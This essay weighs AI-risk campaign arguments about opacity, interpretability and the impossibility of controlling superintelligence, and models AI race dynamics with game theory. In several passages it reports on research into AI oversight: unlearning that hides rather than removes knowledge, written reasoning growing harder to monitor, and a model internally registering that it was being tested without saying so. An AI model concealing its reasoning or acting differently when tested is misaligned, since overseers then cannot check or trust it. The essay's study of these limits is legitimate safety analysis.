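"Written" is the most accurate of these verbs. Engineers build much of an AI system, since they design the network, collect the data and decide what to reward, but they don't write the rules that the system ends up following.

In her briefings to lawmakers up to May 2025, García Martínez explained the phrase "grown, not built". She said that engineers write ordinary software line by line and need to understand broadly how it works, whereas a neural network learns from patterns in data. Looking inside one offers little insight into how it works, she said, which is why people call such systems "black boxes". She advises other campaigners not to mention scheming until they have explained how AI systems work and why scheming might arise, and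 the phrase is part of that explanation.

ControlAI's April 2026 explainer goes straight from AI systems that are "grown, more like an organism" to the lack of any reliable way to control them, omitting the intermediate step that nobody can read the weights. A parliamentarian briefed in 2025 would have learned why developers don't understand their systems, but a visitor to the website has to guess what growing has to do with control.

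PauseAI's main page, *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, has almost no argument from opacity. In the February 2026 version, the closest it comes is the claim that people can't tell what goals a machine will pursue after training. PauseAI doesn't explain why inspecting the machine wouldn't settle the matter, so premise 5 counts as flattened. This weakens PauseAI's argument only slightly, because the full case doesn't need the premise. It also means that progress in interpretability won't make the page out of date, a problem ControlAI does have.

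### Programming, reading and steering

The phrase "grown, not built" combines three claims: no one programmed the system's behaviour, no one can read that behaviour from the weights, and so no one can steer it. These claims are easy to confuse because in ordinary software, the programmer who wrote a rule can also read it and change it.

Even software written by people is sometimes opaque. Leahy repeated a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, which consists of about 20 million lines of poorly documented code. Thousands of settings interact in ways that nobody understands. Anyone who changes a few lines has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then adjust settings until the thousands of tests that failed pass again. Although people wrote every line, they can't read the program in any useful sense and can only change its behavior slowly, by trial and error.

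Leahy told the story to make a different point, which is a better argument than the slogan. Ordinary software eventually becomes too complicated for its owners to improve, so their lack of understanding limits what the program can do. AI developers largely escape this limit because they can add data and chips and get a more capable system without understanding it any better than the last one. If Leahy is right, the gap between what AI can do and what its developers understand will tend to widen, and no engineering limit will force them to stop and close it.

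The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because training can steer systems that nobody can read. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, an essay for general readers, gives the example of a language model after its first stage of training, when it is extremely good at predicting the next word but not very useful. If someone asks it for help with their taxes, it may reply with an obscenity, since people on the internet often do. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, and it helps with the taxes. Nobody had to find the weights responsible for the obscenity, because the algorithm adjusts each weight according to its effect on the score, without using any information about what the weight is for.

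Dog breeders also showed that people can shape what they don't understand, but that they do it by selecting for the traits they notice. They produced dogs that herd sheep and dogs that guard houses thousands of years before anyone had heard of DNA. They also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because they were selecting for the face.

Linch's version allows for this, saying of AI systems that "We can only grow and shape them, and hope the shaping holds." Linch accepts that the shaping probably works up to a point, because companies find and correct behaviour that is openly defiant or embarrassing. He predicts trouble later, when systems can recognise tests, pursue goals more persistently and meet situations unlike any in their training. A critic can dispute each of those predictions, but Linch doesn't present them as consequences of growing AI systems. Adding "and shaped"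 to ControlAI's slogan would remove the suggestion that developers just wait to see what they get.

### Why good behaviour is hard to verify

Opacity does make good behaviour hard to verify. If developers can't check a system by reading it, they have to rely mainly on watching what it does, and there is a limit to what they can learn that way. Suppose a system passes n tests without a single failure, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will face. Its true failure rate, p, could still be about 3/n, because at that rate it would have a chance of

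(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 5 per cent

of passing them all. After 30,000 perfect results, a failure rate of one in 10,000 is still just about believable. A system that handled ten million requests a day could then fail a thousand times a day.

That calculation is favorable to the tests because it assumes that they resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Nobody can draw a random sample from situations in which an AI could seize power. Developers also lack an equivalent of the physics that bridge engineers use to extend test results to untested situations.

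Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found a small example of how a model's behaviour can mislead, which they report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Other researchers had trained models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and the models then scored worse on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined the models' neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the lower scores suggested it was gone.

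The reasoning that many models write out before they answer has given developers a partial substitute for reading the internals, but it may be becoming less useful. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and adds that researchers poorly understand the limits of many of them.

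Opacity removes one way to tell whether a system has good or bad goals. It isn't evidence of bad goals, because nobody can read the goals of a perfectly aligned network either. A person's estimate of the danger should therefore depend on what they think training usually produces, which is the subject of premise 4.

A sceptic can also say that people are opaque, and that employers hire them without being able to read their goals from a brain scan. But employers have long experience of other human beings, and one bad employee can usually do only limited damage. Leahy asked his interviewer to imagine that OpenAI was about to release 80 billion virtual humans onto the internet, then asked whether anyone could guarantee that they wouldn't declare war. The question is effective, but it has little to do with whether AI is grown or built. The virtual humans are frightening because there are so many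 of them, which suggests that opacity is most worrying in a system that is also powerful.

The modest conclusion could be very useful to ControlAI. In a UK poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87 per cent of respondents supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. A company that can't interpret its systems' inner workings, and can test them only where failure would be harmless, would struggle to meet that requirement for a superintelligence. Campaigners can argue this without claiming that nobody can steer AI.

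### How much researchers understand

García Martínez cited a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to support the claim that nobody can read AI systems. Amodei said on a podcast from Norges Bank Investment Management, "Maybe we now like understand 3%" of how they work. The remark suits a briefing because it is short and comes from someone with a commercial interest in appearing competent. But "how they work" has no natural unit, so it isn't clear what the other 97 per cent consists of. By late 2026, researchers measuring different things were giving figures from less than 0.01 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

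The low estimates owed a lot to the discovery that many individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. If so, researchers would have to separate these concepts before they could study the network, typically by training a second network to approximate the first. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in language models were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

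Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others had misread the early evidence. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Other neurons started with one idea and expanded to related ones, like a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

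Sometimes the measuring tools were wrong. One neuron responded to text about the *Titanic*, and an automated tool reported that it also had unrelated functions. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words.

Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's signal can be positive or negative, and he treats each direction as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent made no sense yet. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on how weak a signal one includes and what counts as a single job.

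Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result in November by looking at how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running calculation, scaled by its activation. One neuron in a Llama model became active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it was pushing the model towards "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

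The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right. Cammarata's 90 per cent is a share of the parts, while Hilton is talking about how the whole works. A visitor to a large company could learn what nine out of ten employees do and still not know that the board was planning to sell it. Small gaps also add up. Suppose 3 per cent of neurons are unexplained and scattered at random, and some decision depends on 100 neurons. The chance that researchers can explain all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The unexplained neurons may not matter, but someone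 trying to rule out a hidden motive would want to know whether they do.

Size seems to make this harder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argued that only a few neurons matter at a time. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, about 8 per cent, raised the tested model's prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or part of one) as the smallest. All 23 models were far smaller than the systems that worry ControlAI.

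### Translating a model's activity into text

Other researchers have stopped waiting for a complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was focusing on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

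*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising method for turning a language model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method uses two copies of the model. The first receives a list of numbers recording the original model's activity at some moment and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original model's internal activity.

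When Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, though the model had not said so. A developer can't learn this by watching behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods. These checks were warranted because training doesn't directly reward a description for being faithful or even understandable, and the translator is also a neural network that nobody can fully read.

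Lindsey says that tools of this kind help Anthropic monitor deployed models but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Even more accurate tools would show only the activity that a particular input produces, so they could catch a system plotting today without showing what it would do in a situation it has never encountered. To learn that, researchers would need to work from the weights. Shone and Dunlap made some progress by comparing models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden. Having the original model makes a change easier to find, but nobody has a known safe version of a superintelligence to compare against.

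These results don't affect the claim that nobody programmed the behaviour, since a researcher who discovers what a neuron does is finding something no engineer put there. They do make the "black box" description in the 2025 briefings look dated, because researchers can now learn a good deal about a network's parts, and sometimes about what it is doing, by inspecting it. Premise 5 is narrower and still holds, because no one can yet read a leading model's goals from its internals well enough to vouch for them.

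The claim that nobody can steer AI is now weaker. Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to change how models behaved, and this worked about as well as methods that need special training. Understanding models' inner workings has begun to give developers a second way to steer them, although neither way guarantees how a far more capable system would behave.

García Martínez advises campaigners to keep about 80 per cent of a pitch the same and use the rest to test new material. The 3 per cent quotation would be easy to replace.

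## "Nobody knows how to control it" and the stronger claims beside it

Researchers can steer today's models to some extent, but all three campaign groups doubt that anyone could steer a superintelligence. PauseAI treats control as an unsolved problem, ControlAI writes that no one can control a superintelligence, and Stop AI believes that no one ever could. These claims require different evidence and support different policies.

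### Unsolved, uncontrollable or impossible

PauseAI's claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is the easiest to support. Its FAQ points out that OpenAI is pursuing superintelligence without believing that it has solved the alignment problem. Anyone can test the claim by checking whether each existing method would work on a superintelligence, and a single method that worked would refute it. The claim is enough to support PauseAI's demand for a temporary pause.

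In the April 2026 version of its explainer, ControlAI drops the experts' hedges when it argues in its own voice that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. It says the winner would hand control to the AI because "no one can control superintelligent AIs". "No one can" is ambiguous because an inability may be temporary. No one could fly across the Atlantic in 1900, but two British airmen did it nonstop in 1919. If ControlAI means only that no one can control a superintelligence now, its claim is almost the same as PauseAI's. But its argument about the race works only if people still can't control one when somebody wins. ControlAI would therefore need evidence that learning to control a superintelligence will take longer than building one. That would justify a prohibition for as long as the gap lasted. ControlAI calls for a prohibition as a first step but gives no condition for lifting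 it in the explainer.

Stop AI goes further. In a proposal written on 29 August 2024 and edited on 2 February 2025, it asks for a US federal agency to protect Americans from AI. It wants every member of the agency to believe that controlling an AGI or a superintelligence is impossible, because it thinks anyone else would fail to enforce a permanent ban. But if control were possible, an agency whose members all believed otherwise would be slow to find out.

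A claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". Yudkowsky also distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that", and said that he had only ever used "impossible" to express the feeling. Fifty failed attempts at control would justify the feeling, but they wouldn't prove that the next attempt must fail. Yampolskiy also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures reveal little about a problem's difficulty unless they produce a proof that it has no solution.

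Even the strongest of these claims doesn't imply extinction. Young children don't control their parents, but most are safe because their parents care about them. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that full control is impossible, accepts that losing control to an AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". An activist who argues from loss of control to extinction still needs the premises about what the AI would want, or something to replace them.

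### "Stay safe forever"

Stop AI's central argument is that no experiment can show that an AGI will "stay safe forever, so we should never build it". The claim about experiments is correct. As Scientific American has pointed out, no test has examined how a language model would behave with real power over humanity, because no model has had such power. Even a system that had behaved well for years might do something terrible the next day.

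But no experiment can show that a bridge, a vaccine or a government will stay safe forever either. Stop AI's conclusion also requires the premise that people should build only what they can prove will stay safe forever. Applied consistently, that rule would forbid almost everything. It would even count against leaving AGI unbuilt, since no experiment can show that humanity will survive forever without it.

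Stop AI answers that extinction is irrecoverable. For this reason, Stop AI (2025) placed the burden of proving "absolute safety" on developers in a press release of 16 April 2025, and it repeated the wording in July. The stakes justify a much higher standard than a bridge has to meet, but not a requirement of absolute safety. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and some supporters of AGI hope that AGI will find a cure. If the chance that AGI would kill everyone were one in a billion, many people would accept that risk and many would not, but Stop AI's rule would forbid building it however small the risk.

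Remmelt Ellen, an organiser at Stop AI, has suggested the more workable rule that developers should not build AGI unless they can at least guarantee that the long-term risk is below some tiny threshold. A reasonable person could hold this precautionary principle without believing that control is impossible. It requires an estimate of the risk, though, which the lack of a proof doesn't provide.

The demand for certainty also affects how much Stop AI would ban, because someone who takes extinction as the certain alternative will accept almost any harm to avoid it. Stop AI wants governments to destroy any neural network whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about as many as GPT-4 took, and eventually to lower the limit to 10¹². It compares the lower figure to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's figure was in operations per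 second, whereas the limit applies to the total number of operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each training example. A network with a million weights and a million training examples would be tiny by current standards, yet it would need about 6 × 10¹² operations, six times the limit. Stop AI first suggests phasing out such systems slowly so that infrastructure doesn't collapse, then says that a swift limit would be better because collapse is preferable to extinction.

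The proposal may once have contained a fuller argument. Its numbered citations jump from 31 to 61, but the reference list still includes pages on interpretability, instrumental convergence, the three-body problem and chaos theory, none of which the text cites. Stop AI probably cut a passage that used them, but the passage's argument can't be recovered from the leftover links. Premise 3, about survival and resources, therefore counts as dropped, since a link alone doesn't give readers a reason.

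Chaos theory could have supported only part of Stop AI's conclusion. As AI Impacts explains, it can be used to prove that some things can't be predicted reliably. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an initial error of one part in a million will swamp the forecast after 20 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely will delay that by only ten days. But someone who can measure and correct every day needs to predict only one day ahead. Limits on long-range prediction therefore rule out control only if something also prevents regular correction.

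### Ellen and Landry's argument for 99 per cent

In October 2024, before a planned sit-in at OpenAI's gate, Stop AI made the much stronger claim that AGI had a more than 99 per cent chance of causing human extinction. It reasoned that no one could prove, by experiment or mathematics, that AGI would never want something that led to extinction. Sympathetic readers immediately warned that the figure would put off allies.

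The figure doesn't follow from the reason. Nobody can prove that a particular neighbour will never commit murder, but few people conclude that she almost certainly will. The lack of proof is compatible with a probability of 99 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a billion. By April 2025 Stop AI was still arguing that no experiment could show that such a system would stay safe forever, but now cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for a 19 per cent chance of extinction.

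Ellen admitted that the press release had made a leap and tried to supply the missing steps. He had learned the underlying argument from his mentor, Forrest Landry, a systems theorist. The fullest version is in *The Control Problem*, an essay that Ellen wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model. Its main steps are:

1. A fully self-sufficient AGI would be a population of machines that maintain themselves and make their own parts. It would keep changing as it learned and replaced components.
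2. Some changes would have side effects that helped the components to last or multiply. Those changes would become more common, whether or not any person or machine intended them.
3. Making and running computer hardware involves conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. The changes would therefore gradually make the planet uninhabitable for humans.
4. No control system could detect and correct enough of these side effects to prevent that.

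Ellen calls the process in steps 2 and 3 substrate-needs convergence. Unlike instrumental convergence, it doesn't depend on the AI having goals. In this argument, the hardware's needs would prevail whatever the AI wanted, so even a perfectly aligned AGI would eventually kill everyone. The argument therefore doesn't rely on premises 2 to 4 of the full case, and it differs from the one in Stop AI's proposal, where the danger is what an AGI might come to want.

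The time scale is different too. EA Forum's *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions for this field of research, uses "long term" to mean hundreds of years in practice. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. The 99 per cent forecast therefore covered centuries, but Stop AI published it beside a warning that AGI might arrive within the year, a timeline that Ellen himself rejected.

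Part of the argument, like PauseAI's point about repeated attempts, is that risk accumulates. If the yearly chance of a fatal failure is 1 per cent, the total risk of extinction passes 99 per cent after 459 years. But this assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If it began at 1 per cent and halved each year, the total risk would never reach 2 per cent. Even if it shrank by only a hundredth of its value each year, the total would level off at about 63 per cent.

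One critic made this objection without the arithmetic, arguing that an agent capable of reflection would try to reduce its own failure rate. Ellen replied that a machine's ability to improve its own control has fundamental limits, because it can't correct effects it fails to detect. If he is right, p can't fall below some floor, and the total risk will keep rising. They disagree about whether that floor exists and how high it is.

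Another critic pointed out that semiconductor factories are highly automated, yet their failures don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that factories also depend on people. If too many workers died, others would refuse to replace them, and much of the human economy helps supply the factories with parts, energy and materials. An AGI that didn't need people would lose this incentive to keep them alive, so only its control systems would protect them. This is a good reason to expect people to have less protection than factory workers do, but it doesn't show that the control systems must fail.

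Could an aligned superintelligence foresee the danger and guard against it? A commenter on Ellen's essay thought so, and suggested that it could use error-correcting codes to keep its successors aligned almost indefinitely. Such codes can be remarkably effective. If a computer keeps three copies of a bit, each of which independently goes wrong with probability 0.001, and takes a majority vote, the probability of a wrong result is

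3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

That is three in a million, and adding more copies reduces it further. Ellen replied that correcting errors at one level of a system does little to show how to correct them at a higher level, where it is less clear what counts as an error. A computer can compare a bit with its copies, but nobody has a reference copy of "harmless to people". He added that monitoring a piece of code takes more code, which has its own side effects, and that harmful effects may spread before the monitor finds them. These are serious problems for anyone who promises perfect correction, but the commenter's position could still hold if the rate of serious errors kept falling.

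Critics also doubted that selection would have to favour harmful machines, since designers and institutions can influence which systems succeed. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Control Problem*, a commenter called Mitchell gave the example of India, where most Hindus have long refused to eat cows despite being more intelligent than them and having a use for the meat. Ellen answered that people and cows need almost the same environment, whereas people and machines do not. He also argued that nearly all machines would have to show restraint, because a small group that kept expanding would be enough to kill everyone. That is his best reply, but it assumes that the restrained majority could not stop the rest.

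Ellen's answers rely on what he calls a "fundamental inequality", which is that selection acts on all of a machine's physical effects, while a control system can measure and correct only a small fraction of them. But a small fraction is sometimes enough. A room contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air, and a thermostat keeps it comfortable by measuring one number. Ellen grants that machines can control temperature, but says innumerable other conditions matter as well. He also accepts that the real question is whether the possible extent of control is greater than the necessary extent. The inequality doesn't answer this, because most of the effects that escape control may be harmless.

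One reader thought Ellen had asserted, not proved, that evolution would overwhelm control. Ellen replied that anyone who disagreed would first have to show that the evolutionary forces were simple enough for the machinery to model. That would be a fair demand to make of a company that wanted permission to build an AGI, but it doesn't support a probability of 99 per cent, because whoever gives that number has to justify it. Ellen has said that he never claimed a mathematical proof, and the essay leaves out Landry's formal reasoning.

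The policy may not depend on any of this. When Mitchell suggested that the arguments showed at most a practical difficulty, Ellen replied that "practical unsolvability" would also justify restricting AI development. The weaker claim that the problem is unsolvable in practice is close to ControlAI's.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy's conclusion depends heavily on what he means by control. He asks how humanity could remain safely in charge while benefiting from a superior intelligence, so a solution must provide both safety and human control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it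 takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would be good for them.

He argues that explicit control is unsafe and that delegated control leaves the machine in charge. In *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a summary of the paper, Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen describe the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. One reader objected that they had argued only against the extremes and merely asserted that nothing in between could work. The car example supports this objection, because pulling over at the first safe place is reasonably safe and the passenger still decides whether to stop.

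Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control includes a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey the order without disobeying it. But an employee given the same order couldn't obey it either, and that wouldn't mean her manager had lost control of her. The paradox shows only that no agent can carry out every possible instruction, which hardly matters for safety.

A more serious argument uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will do something unsafe. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker. They could take any program X and write a second program that runs X and then does something dangerous if X finishes. By checking whether the second program was safe, they would learn whether X finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can decide that for every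 program.

Other researchers used this theorem to argue that no one could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. The researchers had assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER replied that developers could in principle design one that didn't.

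*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from the other direction. It gives a proof that no general test for alignment can exist, but argues that this doesn't rule out a provably aligned AI. If a network takes inputs of L bits and always finishes its calculation, someone could in principle verify it by checking all 2ᴸ possible inputs. But inputs of only 1,000 bits would require about 10³⁰¹ checks, far too many to carry out, and the checker would also need a reliable way to judge each output. CSER likewise warns that a program may be unpredictable in practice even if it is predictable in principle. This strongly supports PauseAI's claim that the problem is unsolved, but only weakly supports Stop AI's claim that it is unsolvable.

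An earlier paper, Yampolskiy (2019), concludes more narrowly that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. The result may still be predictable, just as a taxi passenger may be confident of reaching the station without knowing which streets the driver will take. But the passenger needs to know that the driver is going to the station, and whether an AI is pursuing the intended goal depends on alignment.

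Yampolskiy's conclusion became stronger as the text became shorter. In the 2022 paper, he argues that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled" and that people can hope for safer AI but not 100 per cent safe AI. In the summary, he and his colleagues write that "no such design is possible" for a safe superintelligence. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his Daily Philosophy essay for general readers, he writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable". Unlike the essay's wording, the paper's wording allows for a system that people control well enough to survive.

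In the paper, Yampolskiy tries to close this gap by claiming that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where existential risk is concerned. This is hard to accept, because a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be far safer than one with an even chance, although neither would be perfectly safe. He seems to recognise the difference in his own recommendations. In the summary, he suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he calls for more safety research because effort can make AI safer even if it never becomes completely safe.

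Others have used the same work to argue for stronger policies. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, relied on Yampolskiy's paper when he called for a global pause on frontier AI in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argued that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in an imperfect solution, so efforts to make AI safer only enable irresponsible development. Yampolskiy told him that such efforts might raise the chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt thought a change from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Neither derived his figures from a theorem, and a proof that perfect control is impossible wouldn't show whose estimate was closer.

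### What would count as proof

Yampolskiy also places the burden of proof on anyone who says the control problem is solvable. He notes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. It is sensible to ask companies that are spending heavily on superintelligence for that proof. But if neither side has a proof, nobody knows whether control is possible.

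He has also compared permanent safety to perpetual motion, a comparison that *Designing for Perpetual Control* develops at length. A machine that never stops learning would have to stay safe through every change to itself. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because the conservation of energy applies to every machine, but nobody has found an equally general law about control. According to the essay, the problem resembles perpetual control more closely "the longer the term you solve for". The resemblance should therefore be weaker over fifty years than over five hundred, and people who had fifty safe years might use them to decide what to do next.

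PauseAI makes the most modest claim about control but sets a very high standard for ending its pause, since it wants AI to be provably safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that standard in If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which begins with "No." They think a literal proof that a superintelligence would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof describes a mathematical model, which may not match the world. For example, someone might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell, but in the "rowhammer" attack, a program changes it anyway by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically.

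If Yudkowsky and Soares are right and PauseAI means "provably" literally, the pause it wants would never end. For the most powerful systems, it would amount to Stop AI's permanent ban, even though PauseAI claims only that the problem is unsolved. PauseAI may mean something looser, as when people call a medicine proven safe after good trials, but its FAQ doesn't define the term. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* states the demand more clearly, saying that companies should have to show their products are safe, rather than the public having to show they are dangerous. A regulator could apply that rule with whatever standard of evidence suited the danger. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, made a similar point to Hunt when he said that in the real world there is "good enough" and "not good enough" but never "perfect".

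Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their case on the lack of a proof. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff and say faulty seatbelts are not their reason for asking the driver to pull over. To defend that comparison, they have to explain why training is likely to produce a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Stop AI can leave out this explanation, which makes its argument much easier to fit on a placard. But when a company presents evidence that its system is probably safe, Stop AI can reply only that "probably" is not enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares can dispute the evidence.

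## The race between AI companies and countries

Suppose Stop AI is wrong and people could learn to control a superintelligence, but only after ten years of work. If a company can build one in five years, everyone's safety depends on whether the company waits. According to premise 7 of the full case, competition will keep companies from waiting, even if their leaders want to.

### Why two developers might both rush

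A collective action problem arises when each member of a group does best by acting in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. Imagine two AI developers, A and B. Each values winning the race at 100, losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. A careful winner has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hasty winner has a 30 per cent chance. If only one developer rushes, it is sure to win. Otherwise each wins half the time. If both are careful, each can therefore expect

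0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 54.

The same method gives the other payoffs.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 54, B gets 54 | A gets 14, B gets 70 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 70, B gets 14 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 54 if B is careful, and 42 instead of 14 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush. They get 42 each when they could have had 54 by both being careful, and the chance of a catastrophe triples. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could promise each other to be careful, but each would then gain by breaking its promise.

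The dilemma depends on how dangerous the developers think rushing is. If they believed that a hasty winner would cause a catastrophe half the time, rushing against a careful rival would be worth only 50, and neither would want to do it. Each would still rush if it expected the other to, because that would be worth 30 and caution only 10. They would then lack only trust, which they could build by finding a way to check on each other. With these numbers, the dilemma becomes a problem of trust when the risk from rushing passes 46 per cent. Two developers who shared MIRI's fears about haste should therefore find it easier to cooperate than two who thought the danger modest.

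A government can also change the payoffs. If it imposed a penalty of 30 for rushing, a developer that rushed would get 40 against a careful rival and 12 against one that also rushed, less than it would get by being careful in either case.

Countries have no government above them to do this. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, argued in June that every state would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium. Even if other governments could detect the cheating, it said, they couldn't enforce the agreement against a large and powerful country. This objection is serious if governments expect to gain by rushing, but weaker if each believes that winning the race would probably kill its own citizens. A government that believed this would need reassurance that its rivals were complying more than it would need threats of punishment.

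PauseAI relies on that possibility in its FAQ answer to "If we Pause, what about China?" It argues that China's controlling government has even more reason to fear uncontrollable AI, and should welcome an enforceable treaty that stops everyone else. For evidence, it cites only old events, namely Chinese restrictions on chatbots up to September 2023 and a UN Security Council meeting at which only China mentioned a possible pause.

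### More rivals and better information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman extended this reasoning to any number of teams. In their model, each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

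A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams settle where the gain and the loss are equal:

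se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, while teams in a five-team race choose s = 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The formulas for better-informed teams give higher risks.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
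| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can work out when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader always wins, but it cuts its safety until the second team has no reason to compete. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, so with e = 1 a leader that is only 0.2 ahead accepts an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

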